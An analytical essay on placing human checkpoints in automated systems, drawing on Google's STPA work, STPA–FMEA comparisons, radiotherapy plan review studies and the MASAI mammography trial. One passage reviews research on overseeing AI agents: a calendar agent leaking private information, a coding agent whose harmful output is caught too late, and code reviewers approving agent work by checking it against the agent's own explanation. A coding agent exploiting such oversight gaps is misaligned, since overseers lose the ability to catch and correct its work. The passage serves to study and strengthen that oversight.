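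What happens when nobody responds also matters. Google's waiting period gave people a chance to object, and the cut went ahead because nobody did. If each cut needed approval, an absent reviewer would leave a service with more resources than it needs, which wastes money but is much less harmful than an outage. But approving every cut could take a lot of engineers' time, and reviewers who nearly always see correct cuts may stop looking closely. Google could require approval only for large cuts to critical services, or have software compare the two usage figures and send a person only the cuts where the figures disagree.

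Google could test whether such a checkpoint works by feeding the rightsizer false usage figures for test services and counting how many of the resulting cuts engineers cancel before the wait ends.

Google fixed the problems by improving the feedback, which sometimes meant redesigning parts of the system that had seemed unrelated. Falzone and Treynor Sloss do not mention adding human approval. Holthaus treats alerting a person as the fallback when automatic correction is not feasible.

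The case is weaker evidence that STPA predicts failures. Falzone and Treynor Sloss do not say whether Google analysed the rightsizer before the outage, and Holthaus mentions the outage alongside others that Google analysed afterwards. An FMEA team could also have listed "usage figure too low" as a failure mode, but the team might have scored it as easy to detect, because a wait of several weeks looks like a good safeguard. It would have been useful here to follow Leveson and Thomas, who tell analysts to record an unsafe control action even when a safeguard exists, since the safeguard may not work.

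### What Google says it found in advance

Google's most detailed example of a problem found before an incident comes from Google Maps. An outside supplier sends Google lists of closed roads. In the original design, Google's software compared each new list with the previous one and sent only the changes to Maps. Suppose 25th Street appears on a new list, but the instruction to close it never takes effect in Maps. The next list also includes 25th Street, so the software finds no change and does not try again. Drivers still see the street as open. Every component works as designed, but the software treats the last list as the current state of Maps and gets no feedback that could correct this.

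Klein and colleagues report that STPA exposed this flaw while the system was still a design document. The revised design feeds the closures that Maps actually shows back to the software that makes the comparison. They say the work took 26 engineer-hours, and roughly estimate that it would have taken months if the flaw had been found in production. This fix doesn't need a human checkpoint, and paying people to compare closures by hand would have been an expensive substitute for the missing feedback.

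Falzone and Treynor Sloss report that Google has analysed some of its most complex systems, each in a matter of engineer-weeks, and found hundreds of scenarios before they caused an outage. Google is the only source for these figures. They do not show how many of the scenarios would have happened, or how many outages in the same systems the analyses failed to foresee.

Google's engineers write a report after an outage, so the company could count how many later outages in the systems it has analysed with STPA match a scenario already on the list. Hospitals have made this kind of comparison for FMEA and found that teams typically missed about 40% of recorded events. A similar figure for STPA would be more informative than the number of scenarios found.

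The engineer-weeks also seem to leave out the time spent learning the method. Holthaus reports that participants in an early two-day workshop struggled to draw useful control structures. A typical diagram for a Google system has only 10 to 15 boxes, so the analyst has to judge what to leave out. Google later ran a three-day workshop covering all four steps. Attendees liked it, but most did not go on to analyse their own systems. Google now hopes engineers will begin the analysis themselves and an STPA expert will then join them. The people choosing the safeguards are therefore mainly those who build and run the system, with help from a specialist, and the service's users don't appear to take part.

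### STPA and FMEA on the same system

Leveson and Thomas claim that in every comparison with older methods, including a close relative of FMEA, STPA found all the scenarios the older methods found and many more. They add that it took much less time and money.

Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, found the two methods more evenly matched. They studied a car system that warns the driver of a likely collision and brakes if the driver does not react. One author carried out the STPA, and another, who had not seen the results, carried out the FMEA. The FMEA found 21 hazards and the STPA found 22, for a total of 30 different hazards.

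Sulaman and colleagues report that 13 hazards appeared in both analyses, 8 only in the FMEA and 9 only in the STPA, but their hazard-by-hazard comparison gives 11 in both, 8 only in the FMEA and 11 only in the STPA. The error seems to come from two STPA hazards that each match two FMEA hazards. On the corrected figures, STPA missed 8 of the 30 hazards and FMEA missed 11.

Three hazards that only STPA found involve the car braking unnecessarily, and they came from asking what happens if a command arrives too early. The eight that only FMEA found include failures to switch between automatic and manual braking, in either direction. Both had a risk priority number of 80 out of a possible 125, among the highest in the FMEA. Missing these failed handovers between machine and person is a serious shortcoming for anyone who wants to use STPA to place human checkpoints.

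Sulaman and colleagues found that STPA gave a fuller account of what could cause each hazard, but they also noted that it has no step for ranking hazards. They rated severity anyway and classed 16 of the 22 STPA hazards as catastrophic, which would not help much in deciding where to put one reviewer.

Only one analyst used each method, so the study cannot separate the effect of the method from that of the analyst. The FMEA analyst also had much more industrial experience. The two analysts shared 11 of 30 hazards (37%), whereas Shebl's two antibiotic teams shared only 20% of their failures even though they used the same method. Differences between analysts could therefore easily account for most of the disagreement.

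*A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016) tested a larger group, 21 students at the University of Stuttgart, who used FMEA, STPA and fault tree analysis, a method that works backwards from an accident to its possible causes. STPA was the most effective at identifying software safety requirements but took the most time. This supports Leveson and Thomas's claim about STPA's coverage but contradicts their claim about how much time it takes. The students had learned the methods in tutorials, and experienced analysts might get different results.

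### What a longer list is worth

Much of the evidence for STPA comes from people who developed it, teach it or want others to adopt it. Leveson and Thomas refer readers to presentations at MIT's own STPA workshops for their claim about earlier comparisons. Google's accounts come from staff who promote STPA inside the company and recommend it to others. All of these people may well be right, but people are more likely to present an analysis that found something than one that found nothing.

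The most interesting evidence in the handbook comes from systems that had already had an accident. Leveson and Thomas say that in some comparisons the analysts did not know about the accident, and only the STPA analysis found its cause. This is a good kind of test because it checks the analysis against a real event. But Leveson and Thomas do not say how many such cases there were or how many other scenarios the analysts listed. An analysis with 500 scenarios is more likely to include the true cause than one with 50, even if the analysts are no better at judging what will go wrong.

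Leveson and Thomas also describe the four types of unsafe control action as provably complete. This is plausible for the types themselves, since a controller either gives a command or does not, and a command can be wrong in itself, in its timing or in its duration. The four types should at least make omissions harder to overlook than they were for the antibiotic teams, who never listed a missed dose. But the list of hazards can still be incomplete, because analysts have to think of the contexts in which a command is unsafe, and they can leave a controller out of the diagram. Sulaman and colleagues' STPA, for example, missed eight hazards.

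The objection most relevant to checkpoints is that STPA provides no frequencies. It is a worst-case method by design, and Leveson and Thomas do not ask analysts to judge how likely the worst case is. Stakeholders can rank the losses, and analysts can then rank the scenarios by severity because they trace each one back to a loss. But the expected-loss formula also needs the number of errors that arise and the chance that later checks miss them, and STPA does not provide either figure.

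A defender of STPA can reply that nobody knows the frequencies for a new system, and that guesses, such as many of the occurrence scores in an FMEA, may do more harm than good. I find this convincing when the fix takes little effort. Google did not need to know how often a road closure would fail to reach Maps before it added the missing feedback. A human checkpoint is different because it takes up reviewers' time every day. An organisation with 200 plausible scenarios and enough reviewers for five checkpoints needs some idea of which errors are common. Klein and colleagues sensibly sort possible fixes by effort and impact, but STPA does not provide those estimates.

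### STPA for AI systems

In 2024, Rismani and colleagues published PHASE, an early adaptation of STPA to AI that gives guidelines for hazard analysis. Three papers from 2026 go further towards specific safeguards, but none tested its analysis against real failures.

Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, use STPA to decide when an AI agent should ask for confirmation. Their example is an agent that resolves clashes in a user's calendar and emails the people affected. The user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease, the agent moves a work meeting to make room, and its email tells colleagues why. The analysts start with what people value, such as privacy, then identify the corresponding loss and the behaviour that could cause it. They then write rules for software outside the agent to enforce.

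Some rules block an action, some require one and some allow one without asking. The rest require the user to confirm ambiguous or high-stakes actions, such as including private information in an email. This puts the human checkpoint just before the email goes out, where the harm would occur, and lets routine notifications go out without confirmation. Doshi and colleagues checked the rules in a formal model of the agent, using software to search every sequence of actions up to a fixed length. They found leaks without the rules but none with them. The guarantee holds only if the labels that mark information as private are correct, and the search could not reveal a hazard the analysts had not thought of.

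Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, analysed a coding agent inside a generic AI company that they put together from public documents. The company's controllers are the safety staff, the software engineers and the agent itself, which changes the company's code. One unsafe control action is that the safety staff shut the agent down only after it has produced something harmful. This could happen because the decision procedure is slow or a warning arrives late. In the quota outage, too, people had the power to stop the process but did not get the information in time.

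Carlucci and colleagues also used a related method, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), to study how ordinary variation in people's work could weaken the safeguards. They highlighted the review that happens before the agent's code is merged into the company's codebase. Anthropic and OpenAI both describe monitoring their agents after a session ends, so a warning could arrive after the reviewer has approved the code. The reviewer also reads the agent's explanation with the code, and may only check that the two match instead of judging the code independently. If this is right, the checkpoint is in a reasonable place but has poor feedback. The company could improve it by delaying the review until the monitoring result is in, or by having the reviewer read the code before the explanation.

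These findings are hypotheses. Carlucci and colleagues have not confirmed that the hazards occur in practice, and they expect other analysts would produce different lists. They decline to rank the hazards because the frequency data is not public. An AI company could rank them using its own incident histories and records of reviewer workload.

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool in which a language model carries out much of the STPA. The tool creates an entry for every combination of controller, control action and type of unsafe control action, and the model must either fill in each entry or explain why it does not apply.

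Tetteh and colleagues ran the tool with five models on an automatic braking system, an infusion pump and a drone's landing system. GPT-4o listed an average of 45 unsafe control actions per system, while Claude Sonnet 4 listed 183, though both are now old models. When the researchers reran four of the models, including Claude Sonnet 4, the totals mostly changed little, so the fourfold gap probably reflects the choice of model more than chance. They also tested the tool's consistency and its responses to 20 prompts designed to provoke bad analysis, but these tests cannot show which list is the better forecast. If AI makes long lists of scenarios easy to produce, organisations will have even more need of evidence about which scenarios deserve a reviewer's attention.

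## Automated radiotherapy planning: measuring what each human check catches

A risk analysis can suggest where to put a reviewer, but it doesn't measure how many errors that reviewer will catch. Radiotherapy researchers have tried to measure this, and several of their studies concern one automated pipeline, the Radiation Planning Assistant (RPA). The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston developed it, mainly for clinics in low- and middle-income countries. US regulators cleared it in 2023. Its first patient was in South Africa, in May 2024 (Court, 2025, *The Radiation Planning Assistant*).

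A clinician fills in a form called a service request with the radiation dose and the parts of the body to treat. In a prototype for prostate cancer, the clinician also enters the margins, which are the extra tissue to treat around each target in case the patient moves or lies slightly differently. A radiation oncologist must approve the form, and someone must approve the patient's CT scan. The software then outlines the targets and nearby organs and designs the beams. A physician reviews the finished plan, and a physicist checks it in the clinic's own planning software before treatment.

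According to MedImaging's *AI tool automates radiotherapy planning for cervical and prostate cancer* (2026), the software produced high-standard plans in more than 95% of cervical cancer cases and 85% of prostate cases in a large international trial. Reviewers still have to find the plans that fall short, as well as any plan that correctly follows a clinician's mistaken instructions.

### When the checkpoint is on the list of failures

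*A risk assessment of automated treatment planning and recommendations for clinical deployment* (Kisling, Johnson and colleagues, 2019) describes a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) of the Radiation Planning Assistant (RPA) for cervical cancer. Three physicists and a radiation oncologist mapped the process in 30 steps. The physicists then listed 68 failure modes with 113 possible causes and scored each cause separately. Six physicists at four centres in South Africa and Botswana that hoped to use the tool compared the list with their own practice and found no substantial discrepancies.

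The team had better data than most FMEA teams because they had already run the software on about 500 patient scans. They could base some occurrence scores for software failures on counts from those runs. Most of the failures on the list never happened in the runs, so the team estimated their scores, as FMEA teams usually do.

A physician not reviewing the plan comprehensively had the fourth-highest risk priority number, 300. The team scored this failure as unlikely (3 for occurrence) but gave it the maximum of 10 for both severity and detectability, where a higher detectability score means a failure is harder to detect. That score makes sense because a physician who approves a plan after a glance leaves much the same record as one who studied it.

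Kisling and colleagues then rescored the list, assuming clinics would also use a quality assurance programme made for the RPA. The programme repeats some of the software's work by a second method, compares the results with expected values and guides staff through manual checks. The average RPN fell from 91 to 68 and the highest from 504 to 315. The missing physician review stayed at 300 because the programme did not make it easier to detect, and it moved up to second place.

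These reductions are estimates. The team judged each measure to be very, moderately or somewhat effective, and assumed that 20%, 50% or 80% of failures, respectively, would still get past it. Kisling and colleagues also wrote that a physicist or physician reviewing the plan could readily detect many of the human errors on the list, and they recommended thorough manual review by both. They therefore treat manual review as one of the largest risks and also as a main remedy for the others. It can be both, but how far a clinic should rely on it depends on the share of errors it catches, which an FMEA does not measure.

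De Kerf, Barragán-Montero and colleagues (2025), in *Multicentre prospective risk analysis of a fully automated radiotherapy workflow*, asked eight European centres to score the risks of a hypothetical automated process that ends with a manual review. The centres rated that review and the automatic outlining as the riskiest steps. They too doubted that people would recognise the software's errors, especially as people's own planning skills declined.

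### What a check could catch and what it did catch

One way to value a check is to ask which past incidents it could have detected. Ford, Terezakis and colleagues (2012) did this for 15 common checks in *Quality Control Quantification (QCQ)*. Staff at two academic clinics reported 4,407 incidents between 2007 and 2010, none of which harmed a patient. The researchers assessed only the 292 with high potential severity and a random sample of 30 with low severity.

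Physics plan review, in which a physicist checks the plan before treatment, could have detected 63% of these incidents. No other check reached 50%. The best combination of checks could have detected 97%, and adding more checks to it did not help. (The abstract gives the number of checks in this combination as seven but lists eight.) Some common checks, such as measuring the beams of an intensity-modulated plan before treatment, added little to the other checks.

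This is a sensible way to use failure records to decide where checks go, because it measures what each check adds to the others. A clinic that ranked the 15 checks individually and kept the top few could easily end up with several that detect the same errors.

But the percentages describe what the checks could detect if the people doing them never overlooked anything. *Development and validation of a checklist* (Nealon, Court and colleagues, 2022) omits this condition when it cites the same study as finding that physics review detects 63% of errors and that the combination had detected 97% before they affected a patient. The study's incidents also came from voluntary reports, where an error that all 15 checks miss would rarely appear, so 97% looks like an overestimate even for perfect reviewers.

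In *The effectiveness of pretreatment physics plan review for detecting errors*, Gopan, Zeng and colleagues (2016) measured both what the review could have caught and what it did catch. They examined 522 potentially severe or critical near misses reported at one institution over three years, of which 356 had arisen before the physics review. The review had detected, or could have detected, 180 of these (51%). Of the 180, 125 reached the review, and the physicists caught 47 of them (38%). If the same proportions apply to all serious errors that reach the review, it catches about one in five.

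The 38% catch rate could be too high or too low. Errors that the physicist misses get into the records only if somebody notices them later, and leaving out the rest inflates the rate. The rate may also be understated, because a physicist who spots an error may have it corrected without filing a report. Incident reports alone cannot show which effect is larger.

A planted-error test avoids this problem because the testers know how many errors there are. *Utilizing simulated errors in radiotherapy plans* (Gopan, Smith and colleagues, 2018) used six mock patient charts containing 17 errors, chosen from real incident reports for their frequency and severity. Eight physicists reviewed the charts as they would before a real treatment. They had 113 chances to catch an error and caught 67% (95% confidence interval 58% to 75%).

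That average hides very large differences:

| Planted error | Catch rate |
|---|---|
| Wrong isocentre (the point the beams are aimed at) on the reference X-ray image | 93% |
| Planned dose differs from the prescribed dose | 92% |
| Invalid quality assurance | 85% |
| Wrong isocentre in the planning system | 38% |
| Wrong CT scan used for the plan | 0% |

Few physicists saw the wrong CT scan, so the true catch rate for that error could be as high as 39%. Even so, a single catch rate for "physics review" is not much use to someone placing checkpoints. The review is already a good check for wrong doses, but a clinic worried about the wrong scan needs another check, probably where staff select the scan.

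The 67% is probably also higher than physicists achieve in everyday work. Each mock chart contained several errors, whereas most real charts contain no serious error, and people tend to miss things they rarely see. The planted errors were also a different mix from the 125 real ones, so the gap between 38% and 67% does not measure the effect of the test conditions alone.

### Estimating the catch rate from two checks

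Planted-error tests take a lot of physicists' time. *A method for empirically validating FMEA RPN scores* (Kim, Juneja and Viscariello, 2024) proposes an estimate that needs only good records. It works for any error that two successive checks look for, such as the physicist's first review of a plan and the first weekly check of the patient's chart.

Suppose that N errors of one kind occur and that each check catches a share *c* of the errors that reach it. The first check then catches

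N1 = N × c

and leaves N − N1 errors for the second check, which catches

N2 = (N − N1) × c = N1 − N1 × c

The last step uses the fact that N × c equals N1. Solving for the catch rate, and then for the total, gives

c = 1 − N2/N1

N = N1/c = N1² / (N1 − N2)

Over 2,358 chart checks in Kim and colleagues' clinic, the first check caught eight dose calculation errors and the second caught two. The estimated catch rate is therefore 1 − 2/8 = 75%, and the estimated total is 64/6, or about 11 errors. The two checks caught ten, so about one got past both.

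A clinic can use these figures to test the scores in an FMEA. Consensus scores published earlier by a task group of the American Association of Physicists in Medicine imply that the same failure mode occurs in about 0.15% of plans and gets past the checks about 2% of the time. Kim and colleagues' counts imply rates of about 0.5% and 6%. Kim and colleagues concluded that the consensus occurrence score was probably too low for their clinic, but that ten caught errors were too few to reject the detectability score. One more or one fewer catch at the second check would have changed the estimated catch rate to 63% or 88%.

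The estimate can also help a clinic decide where a second check is worth having. For one kind of prescription error, Kim and colleagues estimated a catch rate of 84%, so 16% would get past a single check but only about 0.4% past three independent ones. For a wrong target dose, the first check caught every recorded error, so they suggest the clinic might drop this item from the weekly check.

The method assumes that both checks are equally good, which may not be true. If the second check in the example catches only half of the errors that reach it, then four errors reached it and there were 12 in total. The first check then caught eight of the 12, or 67%. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that people may repeat a check less rigorously than they did it the first time, and they chose physics checks partly because they expected the first and second checks to be similar.

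A shared blind spot distorts the estimate much more. Suppose that, besides the 11 errors in the example, there were ten more of a kind that neither reviewer looks for. The records would still show eight catches by the first check and two by the second, so the formula would still give a catch rate of 75% for the first check and an estimate of one missed error. But there would actually be about 21 errors. The first check would have caught 38% of them, and about 11 would have reached patients.

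When the second check finds nothing, the formula gives the first check a catch rate of 100%, but the second check would also find nothing if both reviewers missed the same errors. Dropping the second check may be reasonable in either case, since it adds nothing. But the clinic should test the first check with planted errors, or with a different method of checking, before concluding that the error is under control.

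### Does a checklist help?

Nealon and colleagues ran their checklist study on plans that the RPA had produced. Eight MD Anderson physicists who knew the system each reviewed ten plans, five of which contained a deliberate error, such as treating the wrong side of the body. Using their usual method, they found 27 of the 40 errors (68%). After a two-week break, they reviewed ten new plans with a 90-item checklist and found 35 of 40 (88%). They caught a wrongly scaled total dose 25% of the time without the checklist and 75% of the time with it.

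Nealon and colleagues point out that practice may explain part of the improvement, because everybody used the checklist in the second round. They therefore ran another study, in which they randomly assigned physicists in training to work with or without a checklist. By then they had cut the checklist to 18 items because most of the physicists had found it too long. Trainees without it found 21 of 40 errors (53%), and trainees with it found 21 of 30 (70%).

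The second result points in the same direction but is weak. The difference was not statistically significant, and the groups were unequal because some people assigned to the checklist dropped out. Those who stayed may have been more conscientious. The paper also reports that trainees without the checklist found an average of 2.9 errors each, but 21 errors among eight people is an average of 2.6. If 2.9 is correct, the improvement was about 12 percentage points, not 17.

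The researchers built the checklist partly from an FMEA of the RPA and took the planted errors from the high-risk failures in the same FMEA, so the study measures how well the checklist helps people find errors that the FMEA team had already thought of. A checklist might even draw attention away from errors that FMEA teams miss. Planting a few errors that appear in incident reports but not on the checklist would test this.

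### Approvals that were not really checks

The RPA also requires human approvals before it starts to plan. *Hazard testing to reduce risk in the development of automated planning tools* (Nealon, Douglas and colleagues, 2023) tested three of these approvals. The participants thought they were evaluating how easy the software was to use, and nobody told them to expect errors.

Four trainee radiation oncologists compared service requests with the patients' prescriptions. All four caught a wrong dose, but two missed an incorrect choice of lymph nodes in a patient with head and neck cancer. They said the form packed too much into a list. The developers reorganised it to show the left and right sides of the body separately, and five new trainees then caught both errors. The test was small, with only nine trainees and two errors, but changing the layout took no additional reviewer time.

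Five radiation therapists reviewed CT scans, and four rejected all three errors. The fifth noticed all the errors and said so aloud, but got distracted and approved every scan anyway. The paper's table lists this therapist as catching one error out of three, which brings the average to 87%, although the abstract gives 83%. An error that the reviewer notices but approves is as bad for the patient as one that nobody sees, so a useful catch rate counts how often the reviewer stops the pipeline.

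The third approval covered the organ and target outlines after staff had edited and re-uploaded them. The researchers deleted ten slices from a target's outline. A software fault spoiled the first physicist's session, and every physicist who took part after the repair missed the gap. On average they rated their confidence in using the system at 4 out of 5.

The physicists said that outlining was not part of their job and that they did not feel comfortable questioning the physicians' judgement. They had also treated the step mainly as an upload to complete. Reviewing the outlines as a PDF instead of in their usual software made errors easy to overlook.

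So the process map showed a human checkpoint after the outlines, but in practice there was none. Nealon and colleagues decided not to rely on this step to catch outlining errors, and instead to have a radiation oncologist review the outlines before the final approval. That matches the reviewer to the task better, but it also increases reliance on the physician's review. The absence of that review was near the top of the 2019 risk ranking, and none of the RPA tests measured how often it catches errors.

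### Five physicists and four wrong margins

*Can physics review catch prescription and PTV margin errors* (Court, Douglas and colleagues, 2026) tested the final physics review with the prostate prototype. Five physicists from one institution, with three months to ten years of experience, each reviewed 20 automated plans. Five plans contained planted errors in the prescribed dose, the margins or both. The physicists had the clinic's standard planning instructions but not the service requests, because Court and colleagues assumed that busy reviewers often don't look at the requests.

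The instructions called for margins of 4 to 6 mm, depending on the target and direction, but in four plans the researchers had entered 3 mm. The software planned well for these smaller targets, so the plans met their dose objectives when checked against the 3 mm margins. When the correct margins were used, the median minimum dose to the prostate (strictly, the dose that 98% of the target receives) fell from 59.0 to 56.2 gray, below the required 57.

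The physicists did fairly well on wrong prescriptions. The first ten plans contained one, and four of the five physicists caught it. Three caught every error in the second ten, but the paper is inconsistent about how many there were. The text gives two, while the table of what the researchers entered shows one. If there was one, the overall catch rate is 7 out of 10, or 70%. The paper's figure of 80% fits two, if the other two physicists each caught one. On either count, nobody flagged a correct prescription as wrong.

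Margins were a different matter. Two physicists did not comment on them in any of the 20 plans and so missed all four errors. The other three caught all four, but they also flagged many correct plans. Their specificity, the share of correct plans that a reviewer leaves alone, was 13%, 31% and 63%. With 16 correct plans, these percentages correspond to the following counts:

| Reviewer | Wrong margins caught (of 4) | Correct margins flagged (of 16) | Chance of catching all 4 by flagging as many plans at random |
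|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest specificity (13%) | 4 | 14 | 63% |
| Middle (31%) | 4 | 11 | 28% |
| Highest (63%) | 4 | 6 | 4% |
| The two who did not comment on margins | 0 | 0 | – |

The last column, which is not from the paper, suggests that some of these perfect catch rates mean little. The first reviewer flagged 18 of the 20 plans, and a random choice of 18 would include all four wrong ones more often than not. Only the reviewer with the highest specificity shows much sign of telling wrong margins from right ones.

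In a real clinic, wrong margins would presumably be much rarer than one plan in five. If one plan in 100 has a wrong margin, even the best of the three would flag about 37 correct plans for every wrong one. Colleagues would have to investigate each warning and would probably soon stop taking them seriously.

The average catch rate for margins, 60%, is also misleading because three physicists caught every wrong margin and two caught none. If misses were independent, a second check would cut the share of wrong margins that get through from 40% to 16%. But the share stays at 40% if the same physicist does both the first review and the weekly check. The double-check estimate could not be used to detect this problem, because it is based on counting catches and physicists who never look at margins would make none.

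Years of experience made no visible difference, and neither did two attempts to help. In the second ten plans, the researchers put "StandardMargin" or "NonStandardMargin" in each target's name. The physicists seem not to have noticed, perhaps because they did not expect that information there. The researchers then added an outline with a 5 mm margin to the first ten plans for comparison and asked the physicists to review them again. Specificity did not improve, though one physicist who had ignored margins began to flag them once the subject had come up.

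Court and colleagues acknowledge that the test was small but doubt that a larger one would change their conclusion. They seem right that this review is unreliable for margins, but the exact percentages could easily change because each depends on one person's judgement of 16 correct plans.

### Moving protection to data entry

The reviewers failed on margins largely because of what they could see at that stage. They could check the dose by comparing a number in the plan with a number in the prescription, but a margin reached them as a three-dimensional shape. Two of the three who checked margins measured them by hand, which is difficult on small, curved structures. The third recreated the margins in the clinic's planning software, which draws them slightly differently from the RPA, so correct margins looked wrong.

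At the start of the pipeline, the same margin is a number on a form, and the person typing it has the best chance of knowing what it should be, so Court and colleagues propose to put most of the protection there. They discussed possible remedies with the study's participants and ranked them by likely effectiveness. Default margins set by each institution ranked first, since staff would then rarely need to type any. An alert ranked second. It would appear when someone changes a default and warn that later reviewers are unlikely to catch a mistake. Checklists, automatic verification, training and warnings in the user guide followed, in that order.

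The developers are now building the defaults and the alert into the RPA. The evidence supports both of these more than it supports adding a second physicist at the end. But the ranking is the opinion of people who had just taken part in the study, all from one well-resourced American hospital. Court and colleagues say its effectiveness still needs testing.

Defaults also bring a risk that a clinician will forget to change them when a patient needs something else. For prescriptions, the 2019 FMEA team gave this mistake an RPN of 252, compared with 162 for changing the default to a wrong value. They thought forgetting was more frequent and harder to detect, because the plan then has the value everyone expects. An alert that appears only when someone changes a default would not catch it. Default margins should greatly reduce typing errors, but patients who need unusual margins may be at more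 risk than before.

Another option is to keep the reviewer but move the review earlier. *Prospective blinded clinical evaluation of a fully automated workflow for prostate radiotherapy*, which evaluates a different automated system, proposes that physicians review the outlines first and look at the dose only if the outlines are acceptable. They would then lose little time to a mistake in the outlines. The department in *Assessing initial plan check efficacy using TG 275 failure modes* found that a daily meeting to review outlines could detect several high-risk errors before anyone had developed a plan. The paper contrasts this with traditional weekly meetings about patients' charts, which caught 55% of simulated errors in a blinded test by Talcott and colleagues. It gives no comparable catch rate for the daily meetings, so the advantage of earlier review is plausible but unmeasured.

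The RPA's developers could test their changes before the prostate version reaches clinics. They could ask clinicians at the hospitals that will use it to fill in service requests for patients, some of whom need margins other than the default. Comparing the number of wrong margins on the approved forms with and without the defaults and the alert would show whether the changes cause more errors than they prevent.

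## Breast cancer screening: a randomised trial of where radiologists are needed

The radiotherapy tests relied on a small number of planted errors. Breast screening involves so many mammograms that researchers can try two arrangements of human checks on real patients and count the cancers missed under each. The Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) did this with about 106,000 women.

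Many European programmes use double reading, in which two radiologists examine every mammogram. In Germany, the two radiologists read independently, and if either sees something suspicious, they discuss the case with a head radiologist (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*). If they still suspect cancer, the programme recalls the woman for further tests. Only about six women in 1,000 turn out to have cancer, so nearly all of this reading confirms that nothing is wrong. Even with two readers, the German programme detected only 70% to 72% of cancers between 2011 and 2016, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*.

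The MASAI trial kept the human checkpoint at the same step for every woman but varied how many radiologists read each woman's mammogram. If a score can predict which mammograms are likely to show cancer, a second reading is much more useful for some women than for others, so the all-or-nothing rule from factory inspection does not apply.

### How the trial assigned readers

Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites in southwest Sweden, split equally between AI-supported screening and standard double reading. They later excluded 19. The trial's registry entry, *Mammography Screening With Artificial Intelligence (MASAI)* (2021), describes the rest of the design. Women aged 40 to 74 were eligible and could opt out. The radiologists knew which group each woman was in, but the women and the nurses who took the images did not.

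In the AI group, a program called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. Radiologists were to recall the women with the highest 1% of scores unless the finding was obviously a false alarm. They could see the score and the program's marks on suspicious areas. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI.

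The software company and the trial's investigators together determined who got a second reader. The company, ScreenPoint, calibrates the score so that roughly 10% of mammograms receive each value, and the investigators, led by the radiologist Kristina Lång, assigned a second reader only to mammograms that scored 10. They could have chosen a lower threshold, as Linköping University Hospital does with the same software. Lyth, Gialias and colleagues (2025) report in *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis of the cost-effectiveness* that the hospital assigns two radiologists to scores of 8 and above, about three times as many women.

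The investigators also had to decide how much harm to accept. Their main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. According to the registry entry, the trial is a success if this rate is no more than 20% higher with AI, "considering the interplay" of interval cancers and workload. At the control group's rate, a 20% increase would mean about 35 more interval cancers per 100,000 women. The researchers therefore made a value judgement about whether less reading is worth that risk.

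### The final results

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the main outcome. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) provides the figures for detection, recall and workload.

| Outcome (95% confidence interval) | AI-supported | Standard double reading | Comparison |
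|---|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 | – |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 | 44.2% fewer |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 | Ratio 1.08 (0.99–1.17) |
| Cancers detected at screening | 338 | 262 | – |
| Detected per 1,000 women | 6.4 (5.7–7.1) | 5.0 (4.4–5.6) | Ratio 1.29 (1.09–1.51) |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 | – |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 (1.23–1.92) | 1.76 (1.42–2.15) | Ratio 0.88 (0.65–1.18) |
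| Sensitivity | 80.5% (76.4–84.2) | 73.8% (68.9–78.3) | p = 0.031 |
| Specificity | 98.5% (98.4–98.6) | 98.5% (98.4–98.6) | p = 0.88 |

The trial narrowly met its target, because the upper end of the confidence interval, 18% more interval cancers in the AI group, is below the 20% limit. By a standard approximation, two more interval cancers in that group would have pushed the upper end past 20%. The best estimate is still a lower rate of interval cancers with AI, and the AI group had fewer that were invasive (75 against 89) or larger than 2 cm (38 against 48).

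The trial data support the claim that 44% less reading by radiologists did not cause a large rise in interval cancers. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* makes the stronger claim of "fewer missed cancer cases" in its headline. There were 11 fewer in the trial, but that difference could easily be chance.

The evidence for the increase in detection is much stronger, though the increase is harder to interpret. Radiologists in the AI group found 76 more cancers at screening, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Randomisation should give both groups about the same number of cancers, but the known totals were 420 in the AI group and 355 in the control group. Some of the additional 65 are probably cancers that would have gone undetected until the next screening round in the control group, and finding those earlier may well help. Others may be overdiagnosed, meaning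 they would never have caused harm. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?* that neither overdiagnosis nor deaths from breast cancer were outcomes of the trial.

This also affects sensitivity, the share of known cancers (those detected at screening plus interval cancers) that screening detected. If the AI group had had 93 interval cancers, the same as the control group, its sensitivity would still have been 338 ÷ 431, or 78.4%. So most of the rise from 73.8% to 80.5% came from finding more cancers at screening rather than from having fewer interval cancers.

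Lyth and colleagues published a cost model before MASAI's final results, and it shows why those results were worth waiting for. They assumed that every additional cancer found with AI would otherwise have become an interval cancer, which roughly halved the interval cancer rate in their model. MASAI's confidence interval excludes a reduction that large. The AI licence cancelled out the modelled savings on radiologists' reading time, so the predicted overall saving came from cheaper cancer treatment and depends heavily on the assumption about interval cancers.

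### Errors that no reader noticed

Radiologists in the MASAI trial cleared 175 women who were later diagnosed with interval cancers. At the time there was nothing to report as an incident, but the later diagnosis reveals these cases whether or not anyone suspected a mistake. Sweden's national breast cancer register also helps identify them, since it receives 98.5% of new diagnoses within a year.

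Some interval cancers grow after the screening and others don't show up on a mammogram, so not every one is a reader's error. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists looked again at the screening mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. They saw signs of cancer in 37 (31%) and found nothing in the other 82, even in hindsight.

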